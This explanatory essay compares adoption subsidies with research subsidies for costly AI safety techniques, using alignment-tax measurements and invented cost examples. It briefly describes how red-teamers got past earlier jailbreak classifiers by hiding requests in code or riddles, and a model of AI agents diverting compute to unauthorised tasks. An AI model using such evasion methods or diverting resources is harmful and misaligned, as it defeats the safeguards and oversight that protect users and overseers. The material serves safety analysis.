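# Subsidising the adoption of costly AI safety techniques or subsidising research to make them cheaper

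## The cost gap and the two ways to subsidise it

Some techniques make an AI system less likely to cause harm but cost more than the methods they would replace. A developer can train a model to resist misuse, filter all its inputs and outputs, or build the system so that engineers can verify some of its properties. Filters need extra compute (the processing power that AI systems run on), and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, the methods that aim at stronger assurance rarely match ordinary systems on performance. Developers may therefore stay with the cheaper method even where the public would gain from the safer one. A government or philanthropic foundation can try to change this by paying developers each time they use the safer technique (an adoption subsidy) or by paying for research meant to make the technique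 cheaper (a research subsidy).

Economists have studied this choice at length for clean energy. For AI, there are formal models of parts of the problem and some measurements of what safety costs, but apparently no study has tested the two subsidies against each other. Much of the reasoning therefore has to come from other industries, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest.

### The safety tax and the cost gap

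AI researchers usually call the extra cost of a safe system the safety tax, or the alignment tax. ("Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it.) The entry on the term at LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to the cost of an unaligned alternative. This includes developer time, compute and lost performance, and much of it is never billed. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all of the system's performance, so people must choose between an unaligned system and none. Real cases presumably fall somewhere between.

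Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, credit the term to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and define it as a marginal cost, that of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one. Their formal model of an AI race shows why the tax need not be a fixed sum. In it, a developer's level of safety follows

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

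where A and α describe how productive safety spending is, and θ describes how far performance and safety pull against each other. A 1% rise in performance lowers safety by about θ%, unless the developer spends more on safety to make up for it. A high θ means a large safety tax. But θ can also be zero or negative, and then the tax is small or absent; Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. The equation is an assumption of their model, and they do not estimate θ from data.

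Subsidies are easier to compare when costs are measured per task, meaning one job that the system does for a customer. The safe technique is the costlier method that lowers risk, and the cheap technique is the less safe method that a developer would otherwise use. The cost gap is the cost per task of the safe technique minus that of the cheap one. Lost performance and delay count as costs. If customers would pay 5 cents less per task for slightly worse answers, those 5 cents belong in the gap. A one-off testing programme of $2 million, spread over 100 million tasks, adds 2 cents.

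Delay is the hardest item to price. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that a company that takes time to test its system may lose the advantages of being first, such as access to scarce talent and data, and customers who find it costly to switch later. They also concede that these advantages sometimes do not exist. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. A three-month delay might therefore account for most of the cost gap in one market and almost none of it in another.

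### Paying the tax or reducing it

In a 2020 talk, Christiano distinguished two approaches to the safety tax. According to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the first is to get the tax paid, either by persuading individual actors or by helping groups coordinate to pay it together. The second is to reduce the tax, either by putting more effort into existing algorithms that are well suited to alignment or by making other algorithms easier to align. According to an account on LessWrong, the target for the second approach is an extra cost low enough that developers would be willing to pay it.

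Neither summary mentions subsidies, but the two kinds fit the distinction closely. An adoption subsidy serves the first aim, because the tax keeps its size and a funder pays part of it. A research subsidy serves the second. Both lead to the same decision by the developer, which uses the safe technique on a task when

g − s ≤ w

Here g is the cost gap, s is the adoption subsidy per task, and w is the developer's willingness to pay for safety, meaning the largest cost gap it would accept without a subsidy. Research lowers g, and an adoption subsidy raises s. A developer has no reason to care whether a 10-cent saving comes from a subsidy or from a better algorithm.

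The choice matters to the funder because it must pay an adoption subsidy again for every task, year after year, whereas a successful research project lowers the gap for all later tasks and an unsuccessful one lowers it for none. If no developer were willing to pay any of the gap, research would have to remove all of it before any developer switched, while a funder with enough money could set s equal to g and get the switch at once.

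An invented example makes the rule concrete. Suppose that developers carry out 100 million tasks a year in some line of work. The cheap technique costs $1.00 a task and the safe one $1.30, so the cost gap is $0.30. Willingness to pay differs from task to task, since a bank that buys code will ask harder questions than someone who wants a birthday poem. Let it be spread evenly from $0 to $0.40, so that each one-cent band holds 2.5 million tasks. Without any subsidy, developers use the safe technique only where their willingness to pay is at least $0.30. The band from $0.30 to $0.40 is a quarter of the range, so 25% of tasks, or 25 million a year, use the safe technique. More generally, as long as g − s lies between $0 and $0.40,

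share of tasks using the safe technique = (0.40 − (g − s)) / 0.40

Developers already use the costly technique on those 25 million tasks without a subsidy, at an extra cost of $7.5 million a year. They use the cheap technique on the other 75 million. Each further cent that either subsidy cuts from the net cost gap moves another 2.5 million tasks to the costly technique.

Whether the safe technique should be used more depends on how much harm it prevents, which the example leaves open. Suppose the developer uses the cheap technique on a task where the safe one would have prevented an expected 50 cents of harm, counting everyone affected. Society then loses 20 cents from the developer's choice. If the safe technique would have prevented only 10 cents of harm, the cheap one is the right choice for now and an adoption subsidy would waste money, though research that brought the cost gap below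 10 cents might still be worth paying for.

### Unpriced harm

When a developer refuses to spend 30 cents to prevent 50 cents of harm, it is mostly because the harm falls on somebody else. Economists call this an externality. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004), a paper on environmental policy, gives the example of a factory owner who pays for labour and steel, and so uses no more of them than necessary, but pays nothing for polluting the air and so has no such reason to limit it. Askell and colleagues point to software that courts use to judge whether an accused person is safe to release before trial. The court buys the software, but the accused suffer from its biases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the case of AI-generated intimate images, whose victims are usually neither the developer nor its customer, and adds that firms have less reason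 to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Willingness to pay is still well above zero for many techniques. Buyers pay more for products they believe to be safe, courts can award damages, regulators can impose fines, and, as Askell and colleagues insist, the people who run and staff AI companies often care what their products do. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, usefully distinguishes problems that competition should reward firms for solving from rare catastrophes. A firm that stopped its chatbots from inventing facts would win customers, but a firm that makes a catastrophe less likely gets no dependable advantage over its rivals, and the benefit may arrive long after the next funding round. Trout's evidence of neglect is thin (press reports of rushed safety evaluations, a disbanded research team at OpenAI, and a survey in which 70% of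 machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority), but the mechanism is plausible. It suggests that subsidies add most for techniques against rare harms and harms to outsiders, and least for techniques that fix faults customers can see.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) also supports this conclusion, using a general equilibrium model. Firms in the model give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to unauthorised tasks. Diversion makes the remaining useful capacity more valuable in production, so prices discourage diversion to some degree. The risk of a shared loss weakens this effect, because the loss reduces the return to production by more than it reduces the agent's reward from diversion. Pinter asked frontier AI systems for plausible values for the model, and their central answers implied little diversion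 for now. Because those answers are guesses, the paper is more useful for the mechanism it describes than for this estimate.

Competition makes the problem worse. In the example, a developer that adopts the safe technique has to charge more or earn less on each task than a competitor that does not. Askell and colleagues describe the same pressure in terms of speed. When one company saves time by cutting its safety work, the others expect to fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs, even if all of them would have preferred that nobody did. They then ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not compete away safety like this. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. If that is right, competition does the most damage where companies do not already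 pay for the harm they cause.

### Knowledge spillovers

Unpriced harm keeps willingness to pay low, and a separate market failure keeps the cost gap wide. When one firm finds a cheaper way to make systems safe, others can often copy it without paying, and the benefit they get is called a knowledge spillover. Jaffe and colleagues add that competition usually forces the innovator to sell its invention for less than its full value, so buyers also get part of the gain. Patents protect only some of the rest. Firms that expect to keep only part of the benefit will therefore fund less research than is worth doing.

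In theory, firms could instead do too much research, because part of what they gain from it may be profit taken from competitors, which adds nothing for society. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge this but cite evidence from other industries that research and development returns substantially more to society than to the firms that pay for it.

Trout argues that AI safety research has the features that make spillovers likely. Its results are mostly ideas and algorithms, which spread more easily than machines do, and its costs come up front. But he doesn't expect too little investment in a good part of the field, since firms have already put heavy effort into refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He expects the shortfall in exploratory work on new kinds of safe system, for which he calls public grants essential. His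 argument applies general economics to AI, and nobody in this literature has yet estimated the size of the spillovers from safety research.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a formal model of a related spillover. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run customer chatbots. The provider's safety training helps every agency, but the provider recovers only what it can bargain for in access fees, so it may invest less than the agencies together would be willing to pay for. The agencies themselves tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits, because lower accident costs let each one take business from the others. Competition can therefore raise safety spending as well as lower it. The paper excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that additional safety data never makes the language model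 less useful, although lost usefulness is the part of the safety tax that worries developers most.

### One instrument for each failure

Jaffe and colleagues conclude that markets leave clean technology "doubly underprovided", and the same logic applies to safe AI techniques. If a funder pays developers to use the safe technique, a laboratory that could halve the technique's cost still stands to lose much of the benefit to imitators. If the funder pays for research instead, developers will still weigh any remaining cost gap against their own losses and ignore those of strangers. As an article on climate policy in the environmental magazine Grist puts it, "Two market failures require the use of two policy instruments". The article cites several studies in which a carbon price combined with research support was more cost-effective than either one alone.

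For AI, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of expert agreement on what safety research should cover, provides the closest thing to evidence that adoption is a problem of its own. It holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. This is expert judgement without a count of incidents, but it is notable in a document about research priorities.

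The climate result does not transfer neatly to AI, because its first instrument is a price on pollution and an adoption subsidy is a weaker substitute. The subsidy rewards the safe technique without charging anyone for harm, so a developer that keeps the cheaper technique pays no more than before. The nearest AI equivalent of a carbon price is liability, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) recommends as a way to make those who deploy AI agents bear the expected cost of the harm they cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain whether existing law can do this, partly because responsibility is split among so many parties. In 2004, when the United States had no carbon price, Jaffe and colleagues defended technology subsidies as a second-best policy wherever the benefits exceeded the costs, but warned that such subsidies become expensive when they replace a price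 on harm.

Each subsidy also acts on more than one failure. Payments for adoption can narrow the cost gap, because early adopters show others that a technique works and producers' costs tend to fall with experience (learning by doing). These payments also enlarge the market for anyone who invents a cheaper version. Research can lead to adoption by shrinking the gap to a size developers already accept, even if they care no more about outsiders than before.

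## What safety techniques cost AI developers

The rule g − s ≤ w represents the cost gap as one number per task. In practice, the gap consists of several kinds of cost, and a payment per task offsets some of them much better than others.

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the burdens of aligning a model into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned version of the same model. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning the model, such as researchers' time, compute and payments to the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model (one that has learned from text but has had no safety training) into a sufficiently aligned one.

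Researchers usually report lost performance in benchmark points, which are hard to convert into money. Leike proposes measuring it in compute instead. If the aligned model needs T% more compute at the time of answering to get back to the unaligned model's score, the tax is T%. One way to spend that compute is to generate several answers and keep the best. A model that needs two attempts at every task, where the unaligned model needs one, carries a 100% tax. If it needs four attempts on 10% of tasks and one on the rest, it uses 4 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90 = 1.3 times the compute, which is a 30% tax. (Leike gives 40%, apparently because he did not subtract the one attempt that those tasks needed anyway.)

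Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost doesn't depend on the size of the model, so it is a smaller share of a larger project. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3 but only about three for later models, because OpenAI could reuse data and code. That saving seems to come more from learning by doing than from a research breakthrough. Leike warns that it may not last, since more capable models will eventually need different techniques.

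A safety technique can also improve a model's performance, which makes the performance tax negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size, and raters on average preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Some techniques also increase computation per query, a cost that Leike uses only as a yardstick. A filter that reads every prompt uses compute even if the model behind it loses no ability. An adoption subsidy offsets this cost most easily, because the cost rises with each use and the developer can show a bill for it. A payment per task can also make up for lost performance if the developer can spend the money on extra attempts or pass it on as a lower price, but a customer who needs a correct proof won't accept a cheaper wrong one. Development costs fall due before the first task, and the payment covers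 them only if enough tasks follow. The $2 million testing programme from the previous section would add 2 cents a task over 100 million tasks but 20 cents over 10 million, so a rate that covers a large developer's costs may not cover a small one's. A payment per task is least suited to compensating for delay, because no money arrives until the system is in use and the funder would have to guess what the lost months were worth.

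Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. He offers no data on switching, but his figure is a useful benchmark for the measurements that follow.

### Filters on prompts and answers

The clearest figures on computation per query come from Constitutional Classifiers, which the AI company Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers are separate language models that read the user's prompt and Claude's answer and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a version for chemical weapons. With the classifiers, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards),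 compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased the computation needed to answer queries by 23.7% and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

A year later, most of this cost had gone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs 3.5% of the compute of the older design. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the new overhead at about 1% of the cost of running the model, which is roughly 3.5% of the older design's 23.7% overhead.

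Testers had got past the older pair of classifiers by scattering a harmful request through harmless-looking computer code, or by having Claude answer in riddles that made no sense without the prompt. The team first switched to an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with its prompt. It catches more of these attacks but costs 50% more to run than the older pair. To save compute, the team then added a classifier about a third of the size, which screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the larger one.

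In the final version a linear probe does the screening. A probe applies a simple formula to numbers that Claude computes anyway while it writes, so it costs almost nothing. On an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word) for a probe, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. Their figures for the four systems are:

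| System | Compute (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Research accounts for most of the roughly 43-fold fall in compute between the exchange classifier and the final system. Probes reduced compute by a factor of roughly 8 and an updated large classifier with a better-engineered pipeline by a factor of 3, which leaves about 1.8 for the two-stage design. The factor of 3 reflects both engineering and better base models, and Cunningham and colleagues don't separate them. They also don't say how much the team learned from running the older system for customers. Anthropic's own staff did the work, which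 suggests that a developer with a large computing bill has its own reasons to reduce this kind of cost.

The other columns need more cautious reading. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the first paper's 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new techniques probably explain little of that improvement. The vulnerability rates are based on only thirteen, two, five and one discoveries, and the team changed the test questions and rewards along the way. Still, it is fairly safe to conclude that security did not suffer as the cost fell, at least against the attacks the testers tried.

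In the invented example from the previous section, if compute made up the whole $1.00 cost of a task, an overhead of 23.7% would make the safe technique 23.7 cents more expensive, and developers would use it on 41% of tasks. If the overhead fell to 1%, they would use it on 97.5% of tasks without a subsidy.

### Lost reasoning ability

Safety training that costs almost nothing to carry out can still make a model worse at its work. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained an open model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. The responses in one dataset, DirectRefusal, were a short fixed thought followed by a refusal, while those in the other, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning. They then tested the model on mathematics and graduate-level science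 questions, and on 1,000 harmful prompts.

Before safety training, the model got 63.4% of the reasoning questions right on average and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the harmful prompts. Safety training with DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8% but also cut reasoning accuracy to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. Training with SafeChain lowered accuracy only to 56.3% but left harmful answers at 30.8%. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end processors. Nearly all of the loss to developers was therefore in performance, and reimbursing them for their training bills would have covered almost none of it.

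Safety training can also lower a model's accuracy without making it safer. On LIMO32B, another of the three models that Huang and colleagues tested, SafeChain lowered accuracy on the science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. These results come from simple training recipes on small open models, so they are weak evidence of the size of the tax at a leading developer.

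Other researchers have since looked for ways to lower the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including better training examples and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods reduce the tax but leave a slight loss.

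A newer method comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, who claim to eliminate the tax. They train on safety and reasoning at the same time and correct each safety update before applying it. If **s** is the change in the model's parameters that would most improve safety, and **r** the change that would most improve reasoning, they replace **s** with

**s** − (min(0, **s**·**r**) / |**r**|²) × **r**

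When the two changes are compatible, **s**·**r** is zero or positive and the safety update is unchanged. When they conflict, the formula removes only the part of **s** that would harm reasoning. The guarantee is approximate because it holds only for very small steps, and training takes larger ones.

On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the new method raised the average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8 and lowered the average for mathematics, coding and knowledge only from 65.5 to 64.8. An older method, STAR-1, left the same model at 82.8 and 61.5. Because Sun and colleagues compare the methods on one model, the improvement comes from research rather than cheaper computation. Those averages leave out false refusals, which rose from 4.7% to 22.3% on harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, and reached 47.7% without extra training on such prompts. Users will meet few prompts like these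 in ordinary work, but when they do, the model will be less useful to them, which is a performance tax by Leike's definition. All of these results come from Sun and colleagues' own tests.

*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theoretical answer to how much of the tax research could ever remove. The theory represents safety and capability as directions inside the model. It defines the tax rate as the squared projection of the safety direction onto the space of capabilities, which is cos²θ for a safety direction of length one at an angle θ to that space. The tax is therefore zero at 90 degrees and 25% at 60 degrees. Young divides the tax into a part that vanishes as models gain internal dimensions and a part fixed by the structure of the data. If this is right, scale alone will lower some safety taxes, but others will stay above zero however large the model is.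 The result assumes that models represent safety and capability linearly.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

Developers can also have a second model read a model's chain of thought for signs of deception or cheating. This works only while the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI tested this with 13 evaluations in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and a monitor could predict its behaviour better, but it used more compute. OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax.

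The post gives no single percentage for the tax, which depends on the models compared and the level of capability required. OpenAI trained each model in the comparison only once, tested capability only in mathematics, science and coding, and left out the extra time users wait for an answer. A payment per task could cover the compute but would not shorten that wait. OpenAI also found that monitors did better after the model had answered follow-up questions about its own behaviour. A developer can ask these questions afterwards, and so pay for them only when an answer needs closer inspection.

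### How the required spending changes with capability

These measurements cover particular models at particular times, but the necessary spending can change as a technology becomes more powerful. Owen Cotton-Barratt's safety tax function gives the safety investment S needed to keep risk within some tolerance at each level of capability C. Some problems have a solution that is cheap to apply once found, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals. For these, S rises until someone finds the solution and then levels off. In computer security, S rises for as long as C does, because new infrastructure keeps giving attackers new ways in. Many problems combine the two patterns, with one large effort to find the main solution and a smaller running cost afterwards.

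If both quantities are in dollars, the safety tax is the ratio S/C. A lasting solution that costs $200 million to find would be a 20% tax on a technology that has received $1 billion of investment, 2% at $10 billion and 0.2% at $100 billion. An ongoing problem might require a 10% tax at every level of investment. The tax can also rise to a peak and then fall to a lower long-run level. Developers who could easily afford the long-run level might then fail to pay at the peak, especially if rapid progress brings it on early.

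A low tax today is therefore weak evidence about the tax on later systems. Leike expects the tax to rise when models take on work that people struggle to evaluate, because training on human ratings will then no longer be enough. The tax also depends on how much risk people accept. Halving the accepted risk may take only a little more spending when a problem is well understood, but nobody knows how hard the problem is for advanced AI, and the spending needed could differ greatly between levels of risk. The function also adds research costs to running costs, so a funder choosing between the two subsidies has to separate them.

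### Reserving expensive techniques for dangerous tasks

Even a very high safety tax can be affordable if it applies to only a small part of the work. Leike gives the example of AI systems that do alignment research. If the compute for that research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%. The same may be true of ordinary use. Most tasks that AI systems do could not cause a catastrophe, so a developer could use the expensive technique only for the few that could, such as work on the next generation of AI models. The objection that competitors will undercut any developer that pays a large safety tax assumes that the tax applies to every task.

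The added cost across all tasks is then

blended overhead = p × (m − 1) + c

where p is the share of tasks that get the expensive technique, m is its cost as a multiple of the ordinary cost, and c is the cost of sorting the tasks, as a share of the ordinary cost. With a technique 100 times as expensive, applied to 0.1% of tasks, and with free sorting, the overhead is 0.001 × 99, or 9.9%. In the invented example of 100 million tasks at $1.00 each, that comes to $9.9 million a year, compared with $30 million for a safe technique that adds 30 cents to every task. But at 1% of tasks the overhead is already 99%.

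Sorting errors can produce such an increase. Suppose that 100,000 of the 100 million tasks are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then sends about 1.09 million tasks to the expensive technique, more than nine in ten of them harmless. The overhead is 108%, and 5,000 dangerous tasks still go through the ordinary system. To keep the overhead to 20%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless tasks. Anthropic's probe is much less precise. It escalates 5.5% of traffic, which is affordable because the next stage is just another classifier, but escalating that much to a technique 100 times as expensive would add 545%. The full system refuses only 0.05% of traffic, so precise sorting seems possible for questions about weapons, where Anthropic could write down in advance what to block. Nobody has shown that tasks can be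 sorted as precisely by their catastrophic potential in general.

It also matters who decides which tasks to flag. The developer knows most about its system, but it has a reason to flag too few tasks, because the extra cost of a flagged task is 99 times that of an unflagged one. An adoption subsidy for flagged tasks could create the opposite incentive, since a developer would gain by flagging harmless tasks if the subsidy exceeded the extra cost. Customers would presumably pay more for a more reliable system for their most important work, such as moving a company's main database, but they have much less reason to do so when the danger is to other people. A regulator could name whole categories of work in advance, but would probably learn about new dangers late. Some dangerous projects also consist of tasks that look harmless one at a time, much like the requests that Anthropic's testers hid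 in pieces of code.

Developers could avoid part of this difficulty by restricting access to certain actions. Companies give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else submit a request, so they don't have to predict who would misuse it. Similarly, if AI agents could take certain actions only through a costly, well-tested system, nobody would need to classify their other tasks. This works best for actions that pass through a single point, such as payments or changes to a model in training. It does little about dangerous advice, which can appear in any conversation.

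### When developers respond to cost

The argument so far rests on the assumption that developers compare what a technique costs with what it achieves. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examines that assumption in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In its model, a developer gives up a limited amount of usefulness for safety and uses this "safety budget" on whatever reduces risk most per unit of usefulness lost. As in Christiano's distinction, outsiders can either reduce the usefulness lost for a given level of safety or get the developer to give up more.

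The model fits what Redwood calls a rushed reasonable developer, one that shares the outsiders' view of the risks but feels forced to move quickly, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. It also fits a developer that cares less about safety but will make concessions up to some total cost, as long as the people who ask for them choose well. Employees who could threaten to resign might get such a deal, and they are well placed to see whether the company keeps it. Both kinds of developer should use a good technique more if its net cost falls.

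Developers choose safety measures differently when they act to satisfy regulators, worried staff or the public. They pick the measures that please those people at the least cost, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most. Besides cost, the choice depends on whether outsiders can understand and verify a measure and which groups happen to like it. Redwood considers this case plausibly the more important of the two, but its argument is conceptual and includes no data on how companies have actually decided.

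A subsidy has less influence on a developer that adopts safety techniques only because of outside pressure. Suppose a technique costs 30 cents a task and prevents 50 cents of harm, but is so obscure that using it earns the developer only 5 cents' worth of goodwill. This developer needs a subsidy of 25 cents a task, while a reasonable developer willing to spend 25 cents on the technique needs only 5. If a regulator has already made the technique compulsory, the subsidy may pay for use that would have happened anyway. Research would have to bring the cost down to 5 cents before the developer under pressure adopted the technique voluntarily. Better evidence that the technique works, if regulators and the public can check it, might achieve more than either subsidy by raising what the developer gains from using the technique.

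Outside pressure also affects how well a developer uses the safety techniques it adopts. A company that installs a monitor to satisfy critics or collect a payment has little reason to make sure the monitor catches anything. Redwood therefore favours techniques that still work when the company is not sincerely trying. It has long been interested in AI control (methods meant to keep a system safe even if the system is untrustworthy), partly because outsiders can test these methods more reliably than they can test whether a model is aligned.

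## How an adoption subsidy works

In the invented example, the cost gap is $0.30 and developers' willingness to pay is spread evenly from $0 to $0.40. An adoption subsidy of $0.10 a task lowers the net gap to $0.20, so the safe technique's share of the 100 million yearly tasks rises from 25% to 50%. The funder pays $0.10 on each of 50 million tasks, or $5 million a year.

### Additional adoption

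Developers would have used the safe technique on 25 million of the 50 million subsidised tasks without the subsidy. The other 25 million are additional adoption, meaning use that the subsidy caused. Half of the money therefore has no effect on adoption, and each additional safe task costs the funder $0.20, twice the posted rate of $0.10.

A higher rate makes additional adoption more expensive. For any subsidy s up to $0.30, the example gives

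cost per additional safe task = $0.10 + s

Each additional safe task costs the funder an average of 11 cents under a subsidy of 1 cent, and 40 cents under a subsidy of 30 cents, which moves every task to the safe technique. The last tasks to switch cost more than the average because the funder also pays the higher rate on all the tasks that a lower rate had already moved. Raising the subsidy from 10 cents to 11 adds 2.5 million safe tasks and costs another $775,000, or 31 cents per added task. A funder with other uses for its money should compare those 31 cents with the harm that one more safe task prevents.

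The fixed $0.10 in the formula pays for tasks that were already safe. Subsidising a technique that nobody uses yet avoids this cost. This is another reason to direct subsidies at rare harms and harms to outsiders, where use without a subsidy is likely to be low.

The funder could also pay only for use above a baseline. With a baseline of 25 million tasks, the same change in behaviour would cost $2.5 million, or 10 cents per additional task. But nobody can observe what developers would have done without the subsidy, and last year's use is a poor substitute because in a growing market some of this year's increase would have happened anyway. Developers who expect the scheme also gain by delaying adoption until it starts, and those who adopted early get nothing while slower competitors are paid.

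### Learning by doing

So far the gap has stayed at $0.30. If developers get better at using the safe technique as they use it, a subsidy this year also makes the technique cheaper next year. Economists usually describe such learning by doing with a curve of the form

g(X) = g₀ × (X / X₀)^(−b)

where X is the total number of safe tasks that developers have carried out to date, g(X) is the cost gap at that point, and g₀ and X₀ are the starting values. The exponent b sets the speed of learning. If each doubling of experience cuts the gap by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.80 and b is about 0.32.

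Suppose that developers have already completed 25 million safe tasks and the gap is $0.30. In a subsidised year they complete another 50 million, so their experience triples and the gap falls to about $0.21. In an unsubsidised year they would complete another 25 million, so their experience would double and the gap would fall to $0.24. A funder that compared only the gap before and after the subsidised year would credit the subsidy with the whole fall of 9 cents, but the gap would have fallen by 6 cents without it.

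The remaining 3 cents raise later adoption at no extra cost. If the subsidy stops after one year, developers use the safe technique on about 47% of tasks in the second year, compared with 40% without any subsidy. The lead shrinks to about 5 percentage points in the third year and 3 in the fourth, because developers would have kept learning without the subsidy too. With these later tasks included, the $5 million buys about 40 million additional safe tasks over four years, at roughly 12.5 cents each. The same payment would achieve much less for a mature technique. If developers had already carried out a billion safe tasks, 25 million more would lower the gap by less than a quarter of a cent.

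Like research, learning from experience justifies a subsidy mainly when it also benefits other developers. A developer that kept all the benefit would have reason to accept some early losses to gain that experience.

The 20% rate is invented, and a real one would be hard to measure. Use usually grows over time, so researchers who fit a curve to past costs can mistake the effect of cheaper chips or outside research for the effect of experience, a problem familiar from solar power. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) suggests a test that avoids this problem when measuring how companies get better at adapting an AI model to their own products. Researchers would give teams different amounts of experience with a model, then compare their costs of reaching the same quality on new tasks. A similar experiment could show whether teams that have run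 a safety filter for longer can run it more cheaply.

Filters are probably the best candidates for learning by doing. A developer can see in real traffic which harmless requests its filter blocks and some of the attacks it misses. Monitors that read a model's reasoning could improve in the same way if somebody checks the alerts.

Training methods are less promising candidates for an adoption subsidy. OpenAI aligned its later models faster than GPT-3 because the team had aligned more models by then, and a subsidy paid per answered question does not give a team more models to align. Sun and colleagues developed their correction for safety updates through mathematics and experiments, not customer use. More use can also raise costs, because a filter that protects more traffic is a more attractive target, and each new attack may require another check.

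### A larger market for cheaper methods

An adoption subsidy can also narrow the gap by making private research more profitable. Suppose a company could invent a method that cuts the cost of the safe technique by 5 cents a task, and could charge developers almost all of that saving. Without a subsidy, developers use the safe technique on 25 million tasks a year, so the method earns at most $1.25 million a year. With the 10-cent subsidy, they use it on 50 million tasks, and the method earns up to $2.5 million a year. If the research costs $4 million and imitators catch up after two years, it is profitable only with the subsidy.

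An adoption subsidy works only if the company expects it to last. A one-year programme that might not be renewed gives little reason to start a two-year project. A funder that pays only for one named technique gives nobody a reason to invent a different one. If the funder always set the subsidy equal to the measured cost gap, developers would be unwilling to pay anything for a cheaper method, because the subsidy would fall by the amount the method saved them.

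### Who keeps the money

Of the $5 million in the example, only $1.25 million makes up for losses that developers would otherwise have taken by switching. On the 25 million additional tasks, developers are willing to pay between $0.20 and $0.30 per task, which is an average of 5 cents less than the cost gap, and they receive a subsidy of 10 cents. The other $3.75 million is a gain, and who receives it depends on the market.

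Economists use the term pass-through for the share of a subsidy that reaches the buyer as a lower price. In a competitive market, the textbook formula is

pass-through = e_S / (e_S + e_D)

where e_S is the percentage by which suppliers expand when the price they receive rises by 1%, and e_D is the percentage by which buyers cut back when the price they pay rises by 1%. If e_S is 3 and e_D is 1, buyers get three quarters of the subsidy. If a shortage of computing power holds e_S down to 0.5, they get a third. In this simple case it makes no difference whether the funder sends the money to the seller or to the buyer, because the price adjusts.

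Pass-through affects adoption whenever developers have to buy the safe technique from another company. Suppose there is a single supplier, and it raises its price by 6 cents when the $0.10 subsidy begins. Developers then keep only 4 cents of the subsidy, so pass-through is 40%. The net gap falls only to $0.26, and developers use the safe technique on 35% of tasks instead of 50%. The funder spends $3.5 million and gets 10 million additional safe tasks, at 35 cents each.

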